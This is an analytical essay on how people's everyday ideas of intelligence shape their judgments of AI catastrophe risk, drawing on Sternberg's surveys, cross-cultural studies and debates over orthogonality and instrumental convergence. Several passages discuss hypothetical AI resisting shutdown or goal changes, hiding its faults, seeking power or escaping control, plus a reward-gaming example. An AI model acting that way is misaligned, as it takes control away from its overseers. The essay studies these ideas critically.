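# How folk conceptions of intelligence shape expert and public judgments of AI risk

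## Conceptions of intelligence and the case for AI risk

A folk conception of intelligence is what a person takes intelligence to be, whether or not they could define it. People's conceptions differ, and the difference may affect how dangerous they expect artificial intelligence to be. One person may picture "superintelligence", the usual word for AI far beyond human ability, as a faster calculator, which is no threat to anybody. Another may picture a master politician who reads people well, makes the right promises and ends up running the country. An AI with those skills and hostile aims might well be a threat.

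AI risk here mainly means the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe or escapes human control, rather than harms such as lost jobs, biased decisions and fraud. No known study has asked the same people both how they conceive of intelligence and how much they worry about AI, so any link between the two has to be inferred from partial evidence.

### Three pictures and a definition

In the calculation picture, intelligence is fast and exact reasoning, as in a chess player or a pocket calculator. In the knowledge picture, it is learning and recall, as in a professor or a quiz champion. In the social cunning picture, it is the ability to read, persuade and outmanoeuvre other people. Most people probably mix these pictures.

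Many AI researchers instead use the goal-achievement definition, under which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many environments. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave it a mathematical form. The definition does not list specific abilities, so calculation, memory and charm all count if they help achieve a goal.

People who worry about AI have long suspected that how others picture intelligence affects their view of the risk. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that what people first picture when they hear "intelligence" often determines their reaction to the prospect of superhuman machines. They often picture book smarts, such as a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, and then object that professional success takes more than intelligence,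 "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this image to Hollywood, whose clever characters use fancy words, know many science facts and have no luck in love. It adds that English has no ordinary word for general mental competence that avoids the nerd stereotype.

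Both texts rest on conversations and films, not data, and both explain the disagreement in a way that suits their own side, by claiming that sceptics have misunderstood the word "intelligence". A sceptic can reply that the texts define the word too broadly. Many things the brain does, such as fearing spiders, are not intelligence, and if the word covers every ability useful for getting one's way, then intelligence is dangerous by definition.

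### Two things called "implicit theories"

Psychologists use the phrase "implicit theory of intelligence" for two different kinds of belief, so readers can easily mistake a study of one for a study of the other. A content theory, such as each of the three pictures, is a belief about which abilities make up intelligence. A malleability theory is a belief about whether intelligence is fixed or can grow.

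The best-known research on folk conceptions of intelligence concerns whether people think intelligence can change. In the foreword to Zedelius, Müller and Schooler's collection *The Science of Lay Theories* (2017), the psychologist Carol Dweck recalls that the research began with children of roughly equal ability who explained failure differently. Some blamed their ability and others their effort or strategy, depending on whether they thought intelligence was fixed. Researchers in her field call people who think intelligence is fixed "entity theorists" and people who think it can grow "incremental theorists".

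What someone believes intelligence is doesn't determine whether they believe it can change. Somebody can think that intelligence is mostly social skill and also that people are either born with it or not. So a study that links "implicit theories of intelligence" to attitudes towards AI may have measured only beliefs about malleability, in which case it has no direct bearing on the calculator and the politician.

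### The argument in four steps

There is no canonical version of the case for AI risk. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs it in three parts. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used six premises. For the purpose of tracing where a conception of intelligence could make a difference, four steps are enough:

1. AI systems come to surpass people in ability.
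2. That ability brings power, such as money, influence and control of institutions.
3. The systems' goals conflict with human interests.
4. People fail to correct the systems in time.

Some versions of the argument combine the claims about intelligence and power. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from the premise that AI will become "extremely powerful", meaning capable of threatening humanity's survival. This obscures the step from intelligence to power, which is where the calculator and the politician differ. Grace treats that step as a gap that still needs an argument.

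The conflict of goals needs the most theory. The standard explanation of why a very intelligent machine might have bad goals begins with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A superintelligent system's only goal could, in principle, be to count the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis concerns what is possible, and does not imply that all goals are equally likely or equally easy for engineers to build in.

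The plausibility of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and deliberately leaves out any richer notion of reason that might include seeing what is worth wanting. The thesis will sound plainly false to a person whose folk conception of intelligence includes wisdom, because they would not call a being that devoted itself to sand intelligent. Bostrom could accept their definition, since the machine would still be good at achieving its goals.

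*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the familiar story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But the orthogonality thesis does not require intelligence and values to be unrelated in practice. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) note that more capable AI models currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. If they are right, we cannot assume that a capable system without that training would agree as well.

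Orthogonality only removes a reason to expect good goals. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, gives a reason to expect trouble even from goals that look harmless. Bostrom argues that an agent that wants something to happen next year has a reason to survive until then, even if it places no value on survival itself. It also has a reason to stop anyone from rewriting its goals, since a version of itself with other goals would not pursue the original ones. Resources and freedom from interruption are useful whether the agent wants to count sand or cure cancer.

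Philosophers have pressed hard on this argument lately. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often travel together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the usefulness of survival does not imply that AI systems would resist being switched off, unless strong extra premises are added. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as a thesis that holds only under some circumstances and needs evidence about particular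 systems.

These are good objections to the inference, but they do not undermine the first of the three claims. They also depend on orthogonality being less of a problem than it looks. Thorstad's values keep him out of the bank, and whether a machine would have those values is the point in dispute. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by listing orthogonality as a further premise that the argument needs to get from power-seeking to catastrophe.

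A machine may learn the wrong goal because designers often reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Thorstad recounts, an agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad doubts that such failures scale up to catastrophe, because modern language models understand what people mean. When told to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research and gave the right moral reasons.

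That exchange is evidence of moral competence, which is knowing moral norms and being able to predict and explain what is right or wrong. The worry about conflicting goals is about moral motivation, or wanting to act well, and an answer in a chat is much weaker evidence of that.

People make a similar distinction when they judge each other. They consider whether someone means them harm, which psychologists call warmth, and whether that person could carry out the intention, which they call competence. People can rate someone high on one and low on the other, but the two judgments tend to influence each other. Myers and Everett find that people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence.

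Convergence supports the last step, the failure to correct a system in time, because an agent with a reason to preserve itself has a reason to hide its faults. Cappelen and colleagues add that safety technology and dangerous capability will not improve at the same pace, so there will be periods when capability is ahead. Over the long run, enough of these periods add up to a high risk, even if each one is short.

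### What each picture would predict

Someone who thinks of intelligence as calculation can easily accept the first step of the argument, because machines surpassed people at arithmetic long ago. They should doubt the step from ability to power, because calculators have been in use for decades without gaining any. Calculators also have no goals and can be switched off. This person should therefore rate AI risk low, with one exception. Cappelen and colleagues mention the idea of superintelligence as sheer speed, a being with human thoughts that computes a trillion times faster than a human. Anyone who takes this idea seriously may conclude that people would have no time to correct anything.

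The knowledge picture also makes the first step easy, since a machine can read everything. It is less clear that knowledge would give the machine power, though it could help a person do harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the feared routes to extinction into accidents and misuse, such as help with making lethal pathogens, and AI that pursues its own goals. The knowledge picture fits the fear of misuse much better than the fear of rogue machines. It may even make an AI's goals seem less worrying, because a system that has read all of moral philosophy ought to know how to behave, but this is again a matter of moral competence, not of goals.

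The pattern reverses when people think of intelligence as social cunning. The step from ability to power needs little argument, because outmanoeuvring people is already a way of having power over them. Cunning also suggests a private agenda, and a system that can persuade its keepers will be hard to switch off. But the first step is now the difficult one, because someone who thinks intelligence is a feel for people may doubt that a machine will ever have it. That person could end up less worried than anyone. Thinking of intelligence as social cunning should therefore go with more concern among people who believe machines can acquire it.

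If intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals across many environments, the step from intelligence to power needs little further argument, because a system with that ability can usually get the means it needs. People can still dispute which goals the system would have and whether anyone could intervene.

All of this is a hypothesis, and one body of evidence counts somewhat against it, at least for experts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that do not simply follow from another disagreement. Causal claims accounted for 40.1% of the roots, forecasts for 25.7%, current facts for 19.0% and values for 11.1%,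 which leaves about 4% for definitions. If the two sides disagreed mostly because they meant different things by "intelligence", the share for definitions should be much larger.

This evidence against the view has limits. The scheme treats whether a smarter system would gain power as a causal question, but a speaker's answer may still depend on what "smarter" brings to mind. Speakers also left 39.7% of their definitional premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues themselves list "underlying conceptualizations of intelligence and control" among the things that divide the experts. And podcast guests who discuss AI for a living don't represent the public well.

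### How much one step can matter

Suppose somebody gives the four steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, each on the assumption that the steps before it have come true. The numbers are pure invention. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.14

Now lower only the second number, the probability that ability brings power, to 0.1, as a person with the calculation picture might:

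0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02

These two people agree on three of the four questions, but one thinks catastrophe is seven times as likely as the other does. Cappelen and colleagues do the same kind of calculation with four safeguards that must all fail for humanity to be destroyed. Someone who gives each safeguard a 90% chance of working gets a 0.0001 probability of destruction, while someone who gives each a 10% chance gets about 0.66.

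Carlsmith's report also multiplied the probabilities of its steps. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, the result was roughly a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. A well-known weakness of this method is that splitting any claim into enough steps, with a modest doubt about each, pushes the product towards zero whether or not the claim is a good one. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted this worry but replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things have to be true. The invented example is also weak because a real conception of intelligence would probably change several of the numbers at once.

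### Reading surveys and experiments

A survey can show that people with a certain conception of intelligence tend to worry more about AI, but not that the conception causes the worry. Someone already frightened of AI may come to think of intelligence as cunning, or a third factor, such as schooling or a taste for science fiction, may produce both.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to different reading materials at random. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in everything except what they read, so a clear difference in worry afterwards must come from the reading. But while researchers can easily change what people read about a machine, they can hardly change what those people have meant by "intelligence" since childhood. An experiment that describes an AI as brilliant tests the effect of that description, which is related to but distinct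 from the effect of people's own conception of intelligence.

Researchers report both kinds of results with a few standard statistics. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Its square, r-squared, is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. An r of 0.3 gives an r-squared of 0.09, which leaves 91% of the variation in how much people worry unexplained. Partial eta-squared, a similar measure for experiments, is the share of variation that one factor accounts for after setting aside the variation due to the other factors in the design.

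Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. At a d of 0.5, about 69% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. None of these numbers measures statistical significance, which is about how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. In a survey of 10,000 people, even a negligible r of 0.03 can be significant.

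The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For two groups of equal size, group membership accounts for about 1%, 6% and 14% of the variation at those values, so even a "large" effect leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

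## Surveys of what people mean by intelligence

The psychologists who first surveyed folk conceptions of intelligence let people describe intelligent behaviour in their own words and then looked for patterns in the answers. Those patterns overlap with the three pictures of the calculator, the professor and the politician, although the surveys weren't designed to find them. The fit is worst for social skill, where it matters most for AI risk. When people include social skill in intelligence, they mostly describe decency, with very little cunning.

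### Shoppers, commuters and experts

The best-known survey comes from Yale. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) reported three experiments, which Sternberg, Conway, Ketron and Bernstein published as a journal article in 1981. In the first, the researchers approached people in a college library, at a supermarket and at a railway station, and asked them to list behaviours typical of "intelligence", "academic intelligence", "everyday intelligence" or "unintelligence". This gave a broader sample than the students that psychology studies often rely on.

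In the second experiment, experts on intelligence and non-student laypeople rated how characteristic each listed behaviour was of an ideally intelligent person and how important it was in defining intelligence. The laypeople also described themselves and took an IQ test. Those whose self-descriptions were closer to the ideal tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.52. This suggests that the folk ideal is related to what the tests measure, though the correlation leaves almost three quarters of the variation in scores unexplained.

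In the third experiment, laypeople read short descriptions of fictitious people and rated each person's intelligence. Their ratings followed the same ideal. This has some bearing on AI, because most people also know about advanced AI only from descriptions, although the participants rated only people, not machines.

The researchers grouped the behaviours by factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that account for most of the correlations between ratings. For example, if people who consider "speaks clearly" very typical of intelligence also tend to consider "converses well" typical, whatever they think of "admits mistakes", a single factor can account for the ratings of both. The analyst calculates how closely each behaviour follows each factor, which is called its loading, then reads the behaviours with high loadings and picks a name for whatever they seem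 to share.

Three factors came out of the laypeople's ratings. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, gives examples of the behaviours in each:

- **Practical problem solving:** sees every side of a problem, reasons logically, spots connections between ideas.
- **Verbal ability:** converses well, is fluent, speaks clearly.
- **Social competence:** admits mistakes, accepts other people as they are, takes an interest in the wider world.

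The researchers named the three factors themselves, and the number of factors was also partly their choice. Sternberg (1983), in *Components of Individual Differences in Human Intelligence*, recalls that psychologists who applied factor analysis to test scores had arrived at anything from one main factor to 120 and had trouble showing which solutions were wrong. He also objects that factor analysis can detect only things on which people differ.

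The factors reflect differences between the people giving the ratings, which is a drawback for a theory of the mind but useful here. If everyone had given "admits mistakes" the same rating, those ratings could not have correlated with any others, and the behaviour would not have been part of a factor. The social factor exists because some people gave social behaviours as a group more weight than others did. Some people therefore probably have a more social conception of intelligence than others, and any link with AI risk requires at least that difference.

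Experts and laypeople agreed closely, and the experts' ratings produced similar factors. This surprised Sternberg, but it may be because psychologists build their formal theories partly from everyday ideas they already hold, as he argued in 1985. If so, the experts' agreement doesn't independently confirm that laypeople have the right idea.

Experts' definitions have changed little. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) reports that psychologists defining intelligence for a 1921 symposium emphasised the ability to learn and to adapt to one's environment. Psychologists defining it 65 years later emphasised the same abilities and added metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself. Adapting to an environment is close to the goal-achievement definition.

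### How the factors fit the three pictures

Of the three factors, practical problem solving is closest to the view of intelligence as calculation, since both involve logical reasoning. But practical problem solving also involves seeing every side of a problem and acting sensibly in pursuit of a goal, and a pocket calculator does neither. People who think of intelligence as practical problem solving should find it easier to believe that intelligence brings power than people who think of it as arithmetic.

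The verbal ability factor partly matches the picture of intelligence as knowledge. It included having a good vocabulary and knowing a lot about a particular field, but also conversing well, which takes more than knowledge. A modern chatbot would do very well on this factor, so people who give verbal ability a lot of weight may already think machines are intelligent.

Social competence, as people in the survey described it, bears little resemblance to social cunning. Someone set on outmanoeuvring others might sometimes admit a mistake for effect, but making a habit of it would be an odd strategy. Accepting people as they are is even further from manipulation. The respondents seem to have had in mind someone who is good to deal with.

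Warmth also appears in research on the phrase "social intelligence". *Social and Emotional Intelligence* (2005) lists the components that Kosmitzki and John identified in 1993. Some would be useful to a manipulator, such as understanding people, taking their perspective and knowing the social rules, but the list also includes being warm and caring. If warmth is part of the concept even when the question is about skill with people, it is unsurprising that people's conceptions of intelligence in general include it too.

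For a person with this conception, "more intelligent" may suggest "better behaved". If they are told that an AI will be far more intelligent than any human, they may expect it to be more tolerant and readier to admit its mistakes. Two steps in the argument for AI risk would then seem weaker to them. The machine's goals would seem less likely to conflict with human interests, and people would seem more likely to correct it in time because it would admit its mistakes.

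The prediction that people with a social conception of intelligence worry more about AI therefore needs amending. It may hold for people who take social intelligence to mean cunning, but those who take it to mean decency should worry less. Myers and Everett found that people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence, as we would expect if decency is the more common idea.

A fairly serious objection to this reading is that the raters judged what was characteristic of an *ideally* intelligent person, and a question about an ideal invites admirable answers. Few people would name a swindler as their ideal, even one they considered brilliant. The wording probably inflated the ratings, but it cannot explain everything, because the shoppers and commuters who drew up the original list were asked only what was typical of intelligence, and they still included decent behaviour.

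People may also have one idea of an intelligent person and another of an intelligent machine. Nobody expects a chess program to be tolerant.

### Intelligence, wisdom and creativity

Perhaps most people consider decency part of wisdom, and it appears to be part of intelligence only when a questionnaire doesn't mention wisdom. Sternberg's 1985 study is the best evidence on this because it covered intelligence, wisdom and creativity together.

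In the first stage of the study, 97 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, and 17 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, listed behaviours typical of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. The professors answered about people in their own fields, and the residents answered about people in general. Then 285 professors and 30 New Haven residents rated each behaviour on their own group's list three times on a scale from 1 to 9, as a mark of intelligence, of creativity and of wisdom.

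Sternberg correlated these ratings across behaviours. A high correlation between intelligence and wisdom means that people considered mostly the same behaviours typical of both.

| Group | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity | Creativity and wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Art professors | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Business professors | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
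| Philosophy professors | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Physics professors | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

Laypeople saw intelligence and wisdom as similar, and creativity as more distinct from both. The business professors considered behaviour typical of a creative person to be, if anything, slightly untypical of a wise one.

The philosophers distinguished most sharply between intelligence and wisdom. But each profession rated a different list of behaviours, and Sternberg warned that the design does not allow direct comparisons between professions. Fewer than half of the professors in each field returned the questionnaire. The result is therefore weak grounds for linking Bostrom's views to his being a philosopher, even though his orthogonality thesis relies on a sense of "intelligence" that leaves wisdom out.

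Each profession's idea of intelligence also seemed to reflect the skills used in its own work. Physicists emphasised precise mathematical thinking and quickly grasping the laws of nature. Philosophers emphasised following complicated arguments, finding subtle mistakes in them and thinking of counterexamples. Business professors emphasised the ability to focus on the essentials of a problem, and art professors emphasised knowledge and the ability to see analogies. Laypeople's idea of intelligence had no such slant. If AI researchers resemble these professors, their idea of intelligence may partly reflect what their own work rewards.

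Sternberg gave 40 Yale students the 40 behaviours that laypeople had rated most typical of each quality, and asked them to sort these into piles by which were likely to occur in the same person. He then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges the behaviours as if on a map, with those often sorted into the same pile close together.

For intelligence, the map had three dimensions, and Sternberg gave a name to each end of them:

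1. Practical problem solving at one end and verbal ability at the other.
2. Intellectual balance at one end and the pursuit of goals at the other.
3. Understanding one's surroundings at one end and "fluid thought" at the other.

Fluid thought, which consists of a grasp of mathematics or space, a high IQ and quick thinking, almost exactly matches the picture of intelligence as calculation. That picture is therefore part of the folk conception, but only at one end of the weakest dimension.

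The pursuit of goals is more relevant to AI risk. Its behaviours include being motivated by goals, seeking out information for particular purposes, and seeing opportunities and knowing when to take them. This is the closest Sternberg's data come to the goal-achievement definition, and someone who thinks of intelligence this way already has a good part of the case for AI risk in mind. But the 38 behaviours that Sternberg's paper lists along the three dimensions of intelligence include no mention of persuading, deceiving or influencing anybody.

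Most of the decent behaviour was on the map for wisdom, where the students grouped concern for others, fairness, listening well, and a willingness to admit and correct mistakes. Admitting mistakes had been part of intelligence in the earlier survey, so it seems to move to wisdom when wisdom is also an option. Sternberg thought that the "intellectual balance" part of the intelligence map was close to the earlier social competence factor. The similarity seems weaker than that, since most of the behaviours there are like recognising similarities and grasping abstract ideas, and only one, listening to all sides of an issue, clearly involves other people.

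This evidence suggests that people expect decency to accompany intelligence more than they consider it part of intelligence. The difference may not matter much for judgments about AI. In another of the 1985 experiments, 40 New Haven adults read 54 mock letters of recommendation. One described "Gerald", who could grasp complex situations and was good at solving problems. Another described "Doris", a quick thinker who questioned social norms and wasn't materialistic. The readers rated each person's intelligence, creativity and wisdom. The correlation between intelligence and wisdom was 0.94, while creativity had a correlation of 0.69 with intelligence and 0.62 with wisdom.

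The very high correlation of 0.94 overstates how completely any one reader confused intelligence with wisdom, because averaging over many readers removes individual quirks and so raises correlations. Sternberg had also assembled the letters from lists of behaviours that people associated with being intelligent, creative or wise, and a letter of recommendation is unlikely to describe someone as clever but unscrupulous. Still, the readers could have called someone intelligent but foolish, and they seldom did.

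Sternberg asked 30 New Haven adults to describe themselves and take four tests. Those whose self-descriptions were closer to the ideal of intelligence did better on a nonverbal test of general intelligence, with a correlation of 0.48. Those closer to the ideal of wisdom did better on two tests of social intelligence, but closeness to that ideal had essentially no correlation with the general intelligence test (−0.01). A sample of 30 is weak evidence, but if the result is right, people tend to see intelligent people as wise even though self-reported wisdom has little to do with abstract reasoning.

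The 1985 results therefore suggest that the orthogonality thesis will sound false to many people. Explaining that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a technical sense answers their objection but doesn't stop them from expecting an intelligent machine to be wise.

All of this evidence is four decades old, and the 1985 experiments included few laypeople. More recently, Aczel, Palfi and Kekecs (2015), in *What is stupid*, studied why people call certain actions stupid, whatever the cognitive abilities of the person acting. They argue that the word reflects an expectation that people will behave rationally. This isn't a replication of the American factors, but it suggests that when people talk about intelligence and stupidity, they judge conduct as well as ability. It is unknown whether the same three factors would emerge today among people who are used to talking to chatbots.

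### Conceptions in other cultures

The factors found in American surveys are not universal, and they may not hold for all groups within the United States. In a 1993 study in San Jose, California, Okagaki and Sternberg found that Latino parents of schoolchildren tended to emphasise social competence in their conceptions of intelligence. Asian and Anglo parents, like the teachers, put more emphasis on cognitive skills. Sternberg and Kaufman report that, without exception, the more a group's parents shared the teachers' conception, the better its children did at school.

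In Taiwan, Yang and Sternberg (1997), in *Taiwanese Chinese Peoples Conceptions of Intelligence*, used much the same procedure as the American survey. In one study, people described an intelligent person. In another, people rated the attributes from those descriptions, either by how often intelligent people show them or by how important they are. The ratings of frequency produced five factors:

- general cognitive ability
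- interpersonal intelligence, or understanding other people
- intrapersonal intelligence, or understanding oneself
- intellectual self-promotion, or putting one's cleverness forward
- intellectual self-effacement, or holding it back

The ratings of importance produced four, with understanding others and understanding oneself merged into one.

Self-effacement has no counterpart among the American factors. It more likely reflects modesty, though it could also fit the social cunning picture, since an agent with plans of its own may want to hide how clever it is. Sternberg and Kaufman note that the Taoist tradition emphasises humility as a part of intelligence, and that the Confucian tradition emphasises benevolence and doing what is right. Both traditions link intelligence to good character more explicitly than the American survey did.

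Chen's 1994 study, by contrast, found three factors in Chinese conceptions of intelligence, namely verbal reasoning, nonverbal reasoning and rote memory. Neither understanding of others nor modesty was among them. Taken alone, Chen's study would suggest that Chinese people hold a mixture of the calculation and knowledge pictures, rather than the unusually social conception that Yang and Sternberg's work alone would suggest.

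Sternberg and Kaufman suggest that the two studies may disagree because they covered different Chinese populations, used different methods or took place at different times. The difference in method is a likely cause. Yang and Sternberg's list of attributes came from people's own descriptions. In an earlier Hong Kong study, Chen and Chen's *Concepts of Intelligence* (1988), university students instead rated items from four popular intelligence tests by how relevant they were to measuring intelligence. A questionnaire limited to test items gives respondents no way to say that modesty is part of intelligence, so the factors it produces will look like the parts of a test.

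The Hong Kong students considered nonverbal reasoning the most relevant skill, followed by verbal reasoning and social skills, then skill with numbers, and finally memory. But in 1982 Chen and colleagues had found that Chinese students regarded memory for facts as important to intelligence, whereas Australian students regarded it as trivial. So the importance students give to memory, which is central to the knowledge picture, varies between studies of Chinese students as well as between countries.

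According to a chapter in Sternberg and Preiss's collection *Intelligence in Context* (2022), the Mandarin term for artificial intelligence in Taiwan is *rengong zhihui*. *Zhihui* is also the ordinary word for wisdom. Taiwanese people distinguish wisdom from intelligence when researchers ask about each, but the name of the technology blurs the two, much as Sternberg's readers did with Gerald and Doris. A Taiwanese newspaper that reports on "artificial wisdom" may give its readers a more favorable first impression of the machines than an English one does.

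Social conduct is even more central to several African conceptions of intelligence. Chewa adults in Zambia emphasise cooperation, obedience and responsibility towards others, and expect an intelligent child to respect adults. The Baoule value politeness and service to family and community. In Zimbabwe, one word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially with people. The Yoruba emphasise listening and seeing an issue in its proper context. Sternberg and Kaufman, who review these studies, stress that all of these conceptions also leave room for cognitive skill.

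*Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021) describes research by Grigorenko and colleagues, who found that the Luo people of Kenya use four terms for intelligence, based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative. Each is associated with a different kind of success. A Luo speaker could presumably say that a machine had a great deal of knowledge-based intelligence but no respect-based intelligence, whereas English speakers have to explain the orthogonality thesis to make a similar point.

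Research in the Kenyan village of Usenge also challenges the idea that intelligence means book learning. More than 95% of the children there have illnesses caused by parasites, and they treat their own and other people's symptoms with herbal remedies. Sternberg and Grigorenko gave the children a test about these remedies as well as conventional intelligence tests. Children who knew more about the remedies tended to score lower on English vocabulary, which they learn at school, but their knowledge of remedies was not correlated with abstract reasoning. Many families saw little point in formal schooling, and some people would not take a studious child as an apprentice.

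Curry argues that all these conceptions share an everyday use of the word, in which calling someone intelligent means claiming that they are comparatively good at solving intellectual problems the speaker considers worth solving. This would explain why conceptions of intelligence vary with conceptions of success, and why intelligence so often suggests virtue. Curry cites research showing that many cultures take earned success as a sign of good character, and that people see someone who flouts social norms as less intelligent.

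If Curry is right, a person who refuses to call Bostrom's sand-counting machine intelligent has not misunderstood the word, because counting sand is not a problem worth solving. But the machine would be just as capable whether or not people called it intelligent.

### Culture and fear of AI

These findings could support several conflicting theories of national attitudes to AI. If the Chewa expect intelligence to come with cooperation and obedience, they might trust an intelligent machine. They might instead fear it more than Americans do, because they would see danger in a clever thing that has never learned respect. Or they might deny that the machine is intelligent and ignore predictions about superintelligence.

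None of these cross-cultural surveys asked people about AI, so the inference is untested. Comparing them with opinion polls about AI from the same countries would be a weak test, because countries also differ in wealth, trust in government, newspaper coverage and use of AI. Any of these could produce a pattern that looked like an effect of culture. A national average is also a poor guide to individuals, as the differences between families in San Jose show.

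Researchers could test this better by asking the same people in one country both sets of questions. Participants could rate behaviours such as thinking quickly, knowing many facts, admitting mistakes and talking others into things as signs of intelligence, and then say how likely they think AI is to cause a catastrophe. The researchers would have to score decency and cunning separately. If they combined the two as "social intelligence", the answers of people who expect a kind machine and people who expect a scheming one could cancel out, hiding a real link between ideas of intelligence and judgments of risk.

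## Arguments over whether intelligence brings power

The second step in the case for AI risk is that ability brings power, yet few of the behaviours that people list under "intelligence" are ways of getting power. Sceptics and worriers have argued about this step mostly through examples, such as dictators, physicists and mice. It isn't always clear whether they disagree about what will happen or only about which words to use for it.

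### Why physicists do not run the world

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, makes the sceptical argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He recounts being asked what intelligence is and giving the goal-achievement definition. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

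Patel then considers a narrower definition, skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes. This is closer to what most people mean, but it no longer ties intelligence to power, because "the physicists are not running the world". He suspects extreme power correlates less with this kind of intelligence than with height. He gives no figures for this comparison, though the general observation is hard to dispute.

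Anyone who argues from superintelligence to catastrophe faces a problem with either definition. Intelligence in the broad sense brings power almost automatically, but it is an open question whether AI companies are building anything that has it. They are plainly building systems that are intelligent in the narrow sense, though it is unclear whether that kind of intelligence brings power. An argument that uses the narrow sense to show that AI is becoming more intelligent, and the broad sense to show that this is dangerous, switches definitions partway through, so its conclusion doesn't follow. Patel thinks people often conflate the two. Companies make AI systems smarter by training them on particular valuable tasks, such as coding, and he doubts that skill at those tasks has much to do with power. He accepts, though, that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives.

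Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because he has authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. By this reasoning, a machine that solved every open problem in physics would still need someone with authority to approve its spending.

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), Adam Elkus makes a similar argument using "friction", the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the obstacles plans meet in practice. The greatest source of friction is other people. When Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine, he relied on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear, so he went to war badly misinformed. If a dictator can't get the truth out of his own subordinates, a program that has to act entirely through other people is likely to have trouble too.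 People are also good at gaming machines, as Uber and Lyft drivers have done by colluding to manipulate the software that sets their prices.

Elkus admits that these objections don't decisively refute the catastrophe scenarios. The Putin example could even support them, because a leader who failed to get what he wanted still did enormous damage. The example also has little bearing on an AI that people choose to trust. An AI doesn't have to seize authority if a company hands it over because the AI does good work. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". Power might pass to machines that way, so his forecast is reassuring only if people keep control of the firms.

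### Capability without power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather not discuss AI in terms of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They split intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A program that could run a bank but has no access to the accounts has capability without power. An heir who owns the bank has power over it even if he lacks the ability to run it.

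This split lets them accept rapid progress in AI and still doubt that people will lose control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Regulators, customers and slow institutions can still hold back a better model. They also reject the idea that biology fixes human ability. People get much of their ability from tools, including AI, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people who use AI.

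Grace makes the same comparison with art. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one with an image generator in late 2022. The agent's advantage over a human with tools may be larger in tasks that need constant quick decisions, because the human loses time stopping to consult the tool.

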